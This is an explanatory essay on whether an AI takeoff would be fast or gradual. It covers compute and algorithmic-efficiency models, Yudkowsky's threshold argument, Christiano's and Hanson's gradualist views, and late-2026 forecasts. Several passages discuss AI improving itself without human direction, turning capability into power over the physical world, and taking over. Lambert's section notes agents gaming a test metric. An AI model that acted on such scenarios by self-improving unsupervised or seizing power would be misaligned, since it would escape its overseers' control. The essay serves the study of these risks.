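# Fast or Gradual AI Takeoff: Which Claims Present Evidence Cannot Yet Test

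## What takeoff means and which stage is in dispute

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability at important work to far beyond it. Nobody has observed one, and researchers disagree about how long it would last. Some expect a fast takeoff, in which AI automates its own research and its capability then leaps ahead within months or less. Others expect progress to stay continuous and keep meeting bottlenecks, so that the same change takes years or decades.

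The idea goes back about sixty years to the statistician I. J. Good (1966), who defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

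The argument gives a direction but no speed, because it doesn't specify how much better each new machine would be than its designer, how long each design would take, or what the work would use up besides intelligence. Good's passage also starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone, so it skips the period in which machines do much of the design work and people do the rest. That period has now begun, so the vocabulary for it matters.

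### What goes into a better AI system

Making a better AI model takes people, ideas and computing power (compute). Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. AI companies use training compute to produce the final model, experimental compute to test research ideas before committing a full training run to them, and inference compute to run the finished model for customers or their own staff. All three draw on the same stock of chips, so using more chips to run AI systems as researchers leaves fewer for testing their ideas.

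Better methods can substitute for more chips. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles if a new method gets the same results from half the compute. Forecasters multiply compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. For example, ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute.

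A calculation by Tom Davidson, who wrote an influential model of takeoff for the foundation Open Philanthropy, shows why it helps to keep the kinds of compute separate. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which explains the model at length, reproduces the calculation. Suppose that training a human-level AI takes 10^32 FLOP over four months, or roughly 10^25 FLOP per second, and that running one copy takes 10^16 FLOP per second. Then a tenth of the training hardware is enough to run 100 million copies, each as productive in a day as a human researcher. These figures are illustrative assumptions. The calculation also leaves out the chips that 100 million researchers would need to run their experiments, which Davidson's full model treats separately as a bottleneck.

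Automating AI research means using AI to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the feedback loop this creates, in which each improvement in AI increases the amount of research it can do, and the extra research leads to further improvements. The loop may be very weak. A coding assistant that saves each engineer an hour a week is enough to create it, though the effect on the pace of progress would be barely noticeable. Whether the loop could ever drive progress by itself, without added people or chips, is a separate and much harder question.

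### The path in four stages

It helps to divide the path from ordinary software to Good's machine by who does the research.

1. **AI as a tool.** People do the research, and AI helps with pieces of it, such as completing lines of code.
2. **AI under human direction.** AI does a large share of the work, including writing code and carrying out experiments. People choose the questions and judge the answers.
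3. **Full automation.** No step of AI research needs a person.
4. **Capability well above human level.** AI far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive work. Many writers call this superintelligence.

The difference between a tool and a directed researcher is a matter of degree. Full automation is a strict standard, because research doesn't meet it if even one step still needs a person. The order of the stages can also be unclear, since an AI system might far outperform people at some research tasks while still depending on them for others.

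People use "recursive self-improvement" for more than one of these stages, which causes much confusion. AISI reserves the phrase for full automation, with no human intervention needed. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026), a newsletter, applies it to any loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Recursive self-improvement is already under way in the newsletter's sense but has not started in AISI's.

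AI in late 2026 is in the second stage at most. According to AISI, AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure, carry out experiments and in some projects test their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, took the closest outside look at a single company when it spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It found that progress there was about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and that much of the gain comes from their using AI as an assistant. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR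 concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

That evidence covers one company, and outsiders cannot check it in detail because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. But some observers dispute even the second stage. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on the subject in July 2025 and reports that some people regard the use of AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

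People who expect a fast takeoff and people who expect a gradual one disagree about full automation and what follows it. They can accept every finding above and still disagree about whether going from full automation to superintelligence would take months or decades. Those who expect a fast takeoff have in mind Davidson's 100 million tireless researchers, while those who expect a gradual one have in mind waits for chips and experiments that can't be sped up. CSET's experts reached no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or to level off.

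### How to time a takeoff

People who disagree about takeoff speed are not measuring the same thing. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, sets out these categories and adds that the criteria for deciding whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. The use of the labels has also changed, since most people would now call a takeoff lasting several months fast, while Bostrom's scale classes it as moderate.

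Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy instead. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff therefore requires growth of about 19 per cent a year for four years. That is about six times today's rate of roughly 3 per cent, at which output takes more than twenty years to double. The definition can be awkward to apply, because a takeoff can be classified only in hindsight and never counts as fast if no one-year doubling occurs.

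Davidson measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone puts it to use. He estimates the time between AI being able to perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and being able to perform all of them. His central estimate was about three years. It depends on a guess about how much more effective compute AI needs to perform all the tasks than to perform 20 per cent of them. His guess ranges from ten times to a billion times as much, with the most weight around ten thousand. Crossing a ten-thousandfold gap in three years requires effective compute to grow about 22-fold every year.

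It is hard to say when takeoff starts on this measure, because there is no agreed way to tell when AI can do a fifth of all cognitive work. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the forecast would worry him less if he were sure AI could not do that already. The forecast also depends on which tasks are counted. Davidson gave a 25 per cent chance to a takeoff of under a year when he counted tasks across the whole economy, but only 10 per cent when he counted tasks within AI research. He expected AI to take over research tasks earlier, so takeoff would start sooner on that count.

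A narrower measure is the time from full automation of AI research to superintelligence, which covers only the period that the two views dispute. Davidson, who belongs to the camp usually labelled "slow", guessed one to twelve months for his nearest equivalent, the time from AI that matches human professionals at practically all cognitive tasks to AI that greatly surpasses them.

### Why "slow" does not mean late

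This labelling has misled many readers. *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, an online post by someone who had long taken "slow" to mean "longer by the calendar", points out that Christiano's word means smooth or continuous, and that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner. Suppose human-level AI is ten years of research away at today's pace. If weaker AI systems help, the pace might hold steady for four years, double for the next two and then quadruple, which would finish the research in six and a half years. If weaker systems don't help until some threshold is crossed, the research takes the full ten years and the change arrives all at once. The comparison assumes that both scenarios need the same amount of research. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff may instead expect most of the progress to come from a single insight, which could come early or late.

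A smooth takeoff can still be steep. Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is very close in height to its neighbours but the slope is dangerous to ski down.

### Why output may lag behind capability

Part of the reason is arithmetic. A reply to the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* assumes that AI can replace human work perfectly, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within one year when AI goes from equalling human output to producing three times as much, which takes the total from 2 to 4 times human output. Four years before AI equalled human output, it produced one eighty-first as much as people did, and the total was about 1.01. Over those four years the total rose from 1.01 to 2, just short of doubling.

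A steady trend thus falls almost exactly on Christiano's dividing line, and small changes in its growth rate push it to either side. If AI output grows two and a half times a year, total output nearly triples in the four years before the first one-year doubling, and the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples each year, total output rises by only half in those four years, and the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI output grows at a constant rate throughout.

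Real economies add further delays because businesses have to reorganise and some tasks need robots or permits. Davidson expected AI to take about three years to become able to do everything, but around ten years for its actual use to spread from 20 per cent of economic tasks to more than 95 per cent. Even an enormous difference in what AI can do would also barely change the economic statistics if AI improved only part of the economy. If AI made half of everything the world buys ten times cheaper and left the other half alone, a basket that used to cost 100 would cost 55. If it made that half ten thousand times cheaper, the basket would still cost just over 50.

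Put these pieces together in one imagined world, with output starting at 100:

| End of year | World output | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 per cent of cognitive tasks |
| 1 | 104 | |
| 2 | 116 | |
| 3 | 135 | |
| 4 | 165 | |
| 5 | 211 | All of AI research, with no person needed |
| 6 | 285 | Superintelligence, reached four months into the year |
| 7 | 600 | |

Output doubles from 104 to 211 between the end of year 1 and the end of year 5, and doesn't double within a single year until year 7, so this takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. It lasts a little over five years by Davidson's measure, somewhat longer than his central estimate. But going from full automation to superintelligence takes four months, which is as fast as most people who expect a fast takeoff have predicted, so both camps could claim to have been right.

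Suppose instead that progress in the laboratories is the same, but businesses hold back from using AI until the end of year 5. Output grows at 3 per cent a year to about 116, then catches up by doubling within a year, without first having doubled over any four-year period. By Christiano's definition this takeoff is fast, even though the research and the four months are unchanged.

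## The case for a fast takeoff

In that scenario, superintelligence arrives four months after AI takes over the last of its own research. People who expect a fast takeoff have two different reasons for thinking the interval could be that short. On the threshold view, an AI that reaches some level of general ability can keep improving itself without levelling off, so it suddenly pulls ahead of everything else. On the steep view, progress in AI software stays smooth but becomes very rapid once AI does the work of human researchers. We should get some warning of a steep rise, but we might get none before an AI crosses a threshold.

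### The threshold view

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best-known advocate of a threshold. In a long series of blog posts in late 2008, he and the economist Robin Hanson, who was sceptical, debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, or "foom". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is the fullest statement of the argument. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents his warnings to general readers.

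Yudkowsky asks how much extra ability an AI gains when it uses its ability to improve itself. He calls this return k, after the symbol in nuclear physics for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium gives rise to. In Chicago in 1942, Enrico Fermi's team slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of such a pile. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. A further twelve-inch pull raised k to 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down. Anyone who didn't understand the physics would have seen no hint of this in a graph of the earlier readings. Because uranium isn't intelligent, Yudkowsky offers the pile only as an illustration.

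The speed also depends on how long each round of reinvestment takes. The Chicago pile grew slowly because it needed the 0.6 per cent of neutrons that appear late. With the same k and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI would also grow slowly if it had to wait for new chip factories, but not if it could rewrite its own code or rent more computers. A return of 0.1 per cent every hour compounds to more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than a hundredfold return once a year.

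Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff" rests on four assumptions. First, the AI makes large gains by doing better computer science than its inventors. Second, it makes them with computing power it already has or can get quickly. Third, it can keep reinvesting them until it is far better than people at solving problems. Fourth, it can turn that advantage into power over the physical world, for example by designing molecular machinery.

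Most of Yudkowsky's support for the first three comes from human evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, but he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. The fossil record shows no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before. Brains also grew as they became more efficient, although they use about a fifth of the body's energy. If more thinking had been of little use, evolution would have favoured smaller brains that did the same thinking on less energy. Brains grew instead, so more thinking must have been worth the extra energy.

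Natural selection raised intelligence by trial and error, and *Homo erectus* could not use its intelligence to choose its next mutation. An AI that redesigns itself would use each gain to look for the next one. Yudkowsky argues that if evolution could produce steady gains without this feedback, such an AI should improve at an accelerating rate. He also thinks minds could be much more intelligent than ours. Psychologists have found many ways in which human reasoning falls short, and he knows of no reason why building better minds should become much harder just past the human level.

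He ranks the quality of minds' design above their size and speed, and ranks their number last, because no number of chimpanzees could do a human's intellectual work. Speed matters because many discoveries have to be made in sequence. A mind running a million times faster than a person's would get through the equivalent of the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Alan Turing in under 21 hours.

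From this he predicts "bottleneck or breakthrough", in which a self-improving system either stalls without human help or enters a fast intelligence explosion. Some systems could fall in between and improve themselves slowly and steadily, but he thinks this range is narrow and that any system in it would be moving towards an explosion.

A well-known weakness of the comparison with chimpanzees is that humans may owe most of their success to language and writing, which let knowledge build up across billions of people. If so, our advantage came from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once, and a smarter AI would gain much less over us than we gained over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky is willing to believe that our ancestors crossed such thresholds, but doubts that all the important ones are behind us. He admits that growth records alone can hardly settle this. Evolution produced intelligence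 without exponentially rising effort, which counts against the claim that better minds always need vastly more hardware. But this is weak evidence about how hard the next step would be for an engineer, and no direct evidence about minds above the human level, because evolution hasn't produced any.

Hanson objected to the method as well as the conclusion, arguing that a new concept should prove useful where data are plentiful before anyone applies it to the distant future. Yudkowsky replied with a point from the economist Robert Lucas. In the 1970s the American central bank tried to exploit a well-measured trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and the trade-off shifted as employers and workers changed their expectations. Similarly, a trend in computer speed measured while humans design the chips may not hold once computers design them. This is a good reason to distrust the old trend,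 but it doesn't supply a new one, and Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions.

He is greatly uncertain what signs of competence an AI would show on its way to superintelligence, and he allows that this period could last months or years, or days or seconds. He is nearly as uncertain about where an intelligence explosion would start. His central guess is somewhere between a program that is merely good at optimising code and an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in parallel. He thinks any system that combines search and intelligence in a way no earlier system has matched might set off an explosion. He gives the next such system well under a 50 per cent chance of doing so, but thinks it much more likely that one will within a few decades. He would therefore roughly expect to see years without an explosion, though critics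 count such years as evidence against his view.

His firmest early prediction is that self-improving systems stall without outside help. AI in late 2026 doesn't test this, because people still direct the research. His predictions for after the threshold are much more definite. The leading project's head start of perhaps seven days would grow into a wide technological gap, and a single system would probably end up far ahead of all the others. He is less sure of this last prediction, because open-source chess programs improved faster once programmers shared their methods, and AI projects might do the same.

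### The steep view

Davidson and Daniel Eth make the case for a steep but smooth rise in capability in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They say their analysis doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability, only on ordinary software improvements that feed back into further improvements.

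Eth and Davidson, like Davidson in an earlier calculation, begin with the number of copies of an AI that its training chips could run. In 2025, the chips needed to train a frontier model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy worked as well as a top researcher, AI would soon do far more of the thinking in AI research than people do. At first, the copies might need too much computation for that. If an AI needed thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson accept this, but expect the computation needed to fall quickly as software improves.

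Companies could also use the savings to run each copy faster instead of running more copies. The copies could become better at research too, especially at choosing which experiments to run, a skill researchers call taste. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, assumes that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times that of a median researcher. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on taste. Those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, so they may not cover the judgement needed for a new line of research that takes years to produce useful results.

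Eth and Davidson argue that all this labour could improve AI even without more chips, because algorithmic efficiency has been rising fast. They cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a model of given quality halved about every four months, partly because chips got cheaper and companies accepted lower profits. Eth and Davidson use the midpoint, six months, as the doubling time for both training and running efficiency. Their ballpark guess is that a huge AI workforce could cut this to a month or two.

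The weakest number in the argument is how much automated researchers would speed up progress, because nobody knows how many improvements remain to be found. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball starts from a claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that individual laboratories make their methods roughly four times as efficient each year. If gains rose in proportion to the number of researchers, ten times as many researchers would raise that to fortyfold a year. Ball thinks this unlikely, because human researchers may already find most of the worthwhile gains. In that case, automated researchers might only double the rate to eightfold a year, or raise it by a fifth to 4.8-fold. People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI research consists mostly of laborious work on small gains, and that laboratories have never had enough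 staff to look for them all.

A workforce of millions still wouldn't be enough to produce superintelligence within months. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which software capacity doubles in the first month after full automation, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, and the stock of chips stays fixed. They calculate that capacity would grow about thirtyfold in a bit under a year and then slow down. They guess that this is similar to today's yearly progress, which also benefits from extra chips. It would matter more because it would start from AI that can already do all of AI research. The much faster rise that worries them would happen only if the doublings kept getting shorter, which requires AI to improve the AI researchers faster than new ideas become hard to find. Critics also expect a shortage of chips for experiments to hold the process back.

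How far such a rise could go depends on the limits of software. In a later paper with Tom Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson estimated those limits by interviewing people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's. A reader objected that the true uncertainty was much wider than the paper's range, so very dramatic explosions deserved more weight. Davidson called the criticism fair and said the estimates were especially speculative.

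### What should show up before full automation

People who hold the steep view expect progress to speed up noticeably while humans are still doing some of the research. They think AI will be able to do most research tasks before it can do all of them, which would let human researchers concentrate on the rest.

The AI Futures Project quantifies this by forecasting uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of researchers or engineers. The forecasters subtract 1 from coding uplift, so that an AI that gives no help scores zero, and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. They then estimate when AI will reach the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the group's forecasters, estimated that coding uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was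 doubling every five months, and that uplift would be 20 at the milestone. On those figures, uplift reaches 3 in January 2027, 5 in June, 9 in November and 17 in April 2028, and passes 20 soon afterwards.

Such a forecast is easy to check in principle, but nobody has a good estimate of its starting point, the current coding uplift from AI. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own uplift at about 4. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to be useful were less likely to take part. If Kokotajlo's other figures hold, the milestone would be reached around September 2027 if uplift was 4 in August, or in the spring of 2030 if it was 1.04.

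The group also extrapolates from revenue. The leading AI company's revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. This is a looser guide than uplift because the group expects revenue growth to fall below that rate soon, and because revenue also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

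They have also graded their own past predictions. In 2025 the project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superintelligent. In August 2026 the group judged that reality was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. The scenario got several things wrong, and its biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. It also said that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't appear to have happened.

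Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, makes a bolder prediction in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. It expects that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. For a 90% success rate, the predicted task length falls to hours or days.

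All these predictions concern the time before full automation. The length of the takeoff itself depends much more on modelling choices. In August the AI Futures Project added to its model the time a company needs to train a new AI system before improved methods take effect, and very fast takeoffs became less likely. Because real research has more steps than the model, co-author Brendan Halstead also made the move from the Automated Coder to AI that matches the best experts at virtually every cognitive task take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. The forecasters made both changes because they had thought of delays the model left out, not because they had seen a takeoff go slowly, and they say there may be others they haven't thought of.

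### Forecasts in late 2026

The forecasts have moved a lot within a year. In April, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave a 50 per cent chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers working without AI. This is a weaker condition than full automation, because human researchers might still contribute something at a company that had both.

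On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the date forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. They cite the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. This implies that AI alone speeds up progress about 1.7 times, which puts progress five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure.

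The new forecast depends heavily on that one assessment. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true acceleration were between 1.3 and 3 times. Applying the same 80 per cent share to both ends gives an AI speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times, and the low end would be a much weaker reason to bring the date forward. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors but doubted that any would change their main conclusions.

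According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence in 2027. He puts the chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent. Ege Erdil, his opponent in the discussion, puts it at around 20 per cent, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

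Paul Christiano, who defined slow takeoff by economic growth, now also expects very rapid progress very soon. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause. In the defence press, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. These forecasts shouldn't count as independent evidence because, as Mowshowitz notes, many of the people who changed their minds in November were responding to the same METR report.

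Yudkowsky's argument yields no comparable date. In 2013 he gave the timing of an intelligence explosion as an example of something people would like to know but probably can't.

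## The case for a gradual takeoff

People who expect a gradual takeoff also have different reasons, which lead to quite different predictions. Paul Christiano thinks each advance in AI will follow a slightly weaker one that people already use, so change will be continuous even if it is quick. Robin Hanson and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think new abilities spread slowly through the economy and leave people with a lasting role. Nathan Lambert and Ramez Naam think AI helps improve AI, but too weakly to cause runaway progress.

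### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of an invention, which may cost more, run more slowly, fail more often or do fewer jobs, than the invention itself. If many people want the invention and a slightly worse version would be almost as useful, somebody will make the worse version first. An AI slightly less capable than a superintelligence should therefore come before superintelligence, and Christiano expects that it would already bring almost as much growth and military power. The same reasoning applies to the system before that one, and so on back to the present.

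The argument depends heavily on the worse version being almost as useful. Christiano considers nuclear weapons the best counterexample. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as more than three thousand times its weight in TNT, and no bomb had come close to that power until the first atomic test three weeks earlier. He thinks this exception arose because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, and armies care a great deal about explosive power per kilogram. He sees no comparable reason to expect a sudden jump in AI.

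Yudkowsky's comparison with Fermi's nuclear pile suggests that a threshold for sudden takeoff might lie at the point where AI can sustain its own progress. A pile in which each neutron produces 0.99 new ones differs only slightly from one in which each produces 1.01, but the reaction dies down in the first and grows in the second until somebody stops it. Christiano answers that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. While people still do the rest of the research, mediocre help already speeds up progress a little, and better help speeds it up more. Progress should therefore quicken well before AI could sustain it alone. This is a good reason to expect some warning, but it doesn't limit how steep the rise could become.

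He also doubts that progress would jump when AI research no longer needs people. He expects that by then people will be adding only modestly to a process that mostly runs without them. Chess followed this pattern. For some years after a computer beat the world champion, a strong player working with a chess program could beat the program alone. The player's contribution then dwindled to nothing, and the programs didn't suddenly improve when people stopped helping. Research would go differently if a few human steps ended up holding up everything else, the situation Amdahl's law describes in computing.

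When Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed the essay, Yudkowsky first objected to its claim that a slower takeoff means faster progress. He pointed out that gradualists usually expected AI's large effects to arrive at a later date than he did, even if they expected them to arrive earlier relative to superintelligence.

Timing is a bigger problem for Christiano's argument than wording. Weaker systems can transform the economy only if businesses have time to adopt them. If a new generation of AI appears every six months and a hospital takes five years to change how it works, ten generations pass before the first has had its full effect. Superintelligence could then arrive before weaker systems have transformed the economy. A gradualist can reply that whatever delays the use of weak AI should also delay the use of strong AI. That reply is reasonable for hospitals but much less convincing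 for an AI company, which can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready.

Christiano's argument implies that, before full automation, AI systems will become steadily more useful as researchers, several companies will have similar systems, and economic growth will pick up early. After full automation, it implies only that progress will continue from whatever pace it has already reached.

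### How little divides Christiano from the steep fast view

Eth and Davidson also expect weaker AI researchers before stronger ones, and progress that speeds up while people are still involved. The next year's evidence can therefore settle very little between them and Christiano. Suppose that coding uplift rises from 3 in January 2027 to 9 in November, as Kokotajlo's figures imply, and that METR returns to Anthropic and finds progress running at three times the old pace instead of twice. Someone who expects a steep takeoff would see the run-up to an explosion. Christiano could accept the same numbers, because each system would be somewhat better than the one before. If uplift instead stayed near 2 all year, both sides would conclude that full automation is further off than they had thought, but neither would have to change its view of what happens after that.

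The two sides could disagree about world output, because Christiano's slow takeoff has to start with a four-year doubling. But one year of growth figures would do little to settle the matter. Output can double in four years with growth of only 5 per cent in the first year, followed by 10, 25 and 40 per cent. The world economy grew by more than 5 per cent in 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic, so growth at that rate in 2027 would prove little. If growth were 3 per cent instead, a four-year doubling could still begin later.

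An abrupt change would be more informative. If a company's models failed at most research tasks in the spring and could do all of them by the summer, with no middling version in between, Christiano, Eth and Davidson would all have been wrong, and Yudkowsky's threshold would look much more likely. We could therefore learn something about thresholds in the next year while learning almost nothing about which of the two smooth views is right.

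The same person can hold both views. Davidson, usually counted in the slow camp, co-wrote the case for a steep takeoff, and Christiano now expects very rapid progress. The two positions still differ mostly over whether better software could sustain the acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. Christiano's argument about worse versions has no bearing on that question.

### Slow spread and a lasting human role

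Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about who would make the gains. Their debate began with Hanson's imaginary company UberTool, which asks investors for money to build tools that improve its own tools. It expects to get so far ahead that it can take over one industry after another. Hanson asked what would make such a pitch believable. His real example was the 1960s laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. It built early hypertext and shared-screen systems, partly so that its staff could use them to build better ones. The tools were impressive, but the laboratory never got far ahead of the rest of the world.

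Hanson concludes that ability comes from a huge number of small innovations that many organisations make, sell and copy. In his view, no single project could produce enough of them to overtake everyone else, and the economy would improve more or less together. But he thinks growth could speed up dramatically. World output doubled roughly every thousand years when most people farmed and every couple of decades in the industrial age, and he has suggested that another such change could cut the doubling time to months or even weeks. His view is gradual in the sense that the gains would be widely shared, though they might come very quickly.

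Someone who expects a fast takeoff can answer that Engelbart's tools never made his staff smarter, and that he couldn't make a million copies of his best engineer. An AI company might be able to do both. Hanson can still point out that the company buys its chips from others and that rivals copy good methods. Yudkowsky allowed for such copying when he mentioned the open-source chess programs.

For a long time Hanson also expected human-level AI to be very far away. In the early 2010s he asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and most told him 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total. With Keller Scholl he later studied about 1,500 expert reports on how automated 832 American occupations were between 1999 and 2019, and found no sign that automation was speeding up. Both pieces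 of evidence predate today's language models, and the estimate of centuries now looks far too long.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more detailed case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. Their first premise is that a new AI method has to become a useful product, that people then have to reorganise their work around it, and that each step can only happen so fast. Electric motors illustrate the second step. Factory owners gained little by replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings around many small motors.

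Their second premise is that organisations are rightly cautious where mistakes can do serious harm. Many American hospitals used a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, until outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. The third is that people will choose to stay in charge. As machines took over heavy lifting, people moved to operating them, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of jobs to consist of directing and checking AI.

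The economist Noah Smith doubts that technologies always spread so slowly. In Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* he argues that businesses adopt a technology once it is useful enough to be worth the cost, and that its effect on their productivity is then rapid and soon over. He cites research on computer-controlled machinery and on electrification, which Narayanan and Kapoor also use as an example. If he is right, slow adoption today may mean only that AI isn't yet useful enough in most industries.

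The more basic objection is that an AI company doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt its models. It could automate its own research while hospitals and factories were still arranging trials. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that capability differs from power. A very capable AI in a data centre would still need test results, factories and people's permission to do much in the world, and it might need feedback from real use to keep improving. This counts against Yudkowsky's assumption that an AI could quickly turn capability into power over the physical world, but it does much less to show that the leap in capability wouldn't happen.

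Narayanan and Kapoor predict that in the years before full automation, AI's test scores will run far ahead of its economic effects. Davidson predicts this too. Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about very capable AI are more distinctive. They expect people to remain in control of it, and even advanced systems to do no better than trained people at some tasks, such as forecasting elections, where chance limits what anyone can know.

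### A loop with losses

The arguments most relevant to a software intelligence explosion come from people who accept that AI already helps build AI. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, 2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes that a runaway loop would require that AI can keep producing its own successors, that each successor brings a bigger improvement than the last, and that friction doesn't use up the gains. He thinks friction will weaken every part of this loop.

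The first friction is that AI is good at improving one number at a time. An AI agent, which carries out a task by itself, can find ways to reduce a model's errors on a test, but a model with fewer errors isn't always more useful to people. Lambert estimates that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in the final stage of training comes from gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance without making the model worse at something else. The best researchers get many ideas to work together. When Lambert was a doctoral student, an earlier attempt to automate model design, called AutoML, attracted great excitement, but it never changed how he did his job.

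Lambert also expects quickly diminishing returns from adding agents. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four, but few people can direct thirty or forty, and hardly anyone could think of 300 worthwhile tasks a day. Copies of the same model also tend to have similar ideas. The last friction is political, because people decide who gets the chips. Lambert doubts that any company would give AI billions of dollars' worth of chips for experiments that no person supervises, but he thinks this friction has only a minor effect on the speed of progress.

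Lambert therefore expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He still expects at least a year of rapid gains, and he thinks AI could soon be able to do the work of most remote workers. But he doubts AI can find the next fundamentally new approach, one comparable to training models to reason at length before answering.

He had made a similar case against the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*. There he borrowed the idea of a "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Allen's evidence was that patents per thousand people peaked in the late nineteenth century. This is weak evidence because the number of patents also depends on the law and on what companies choose to patent.

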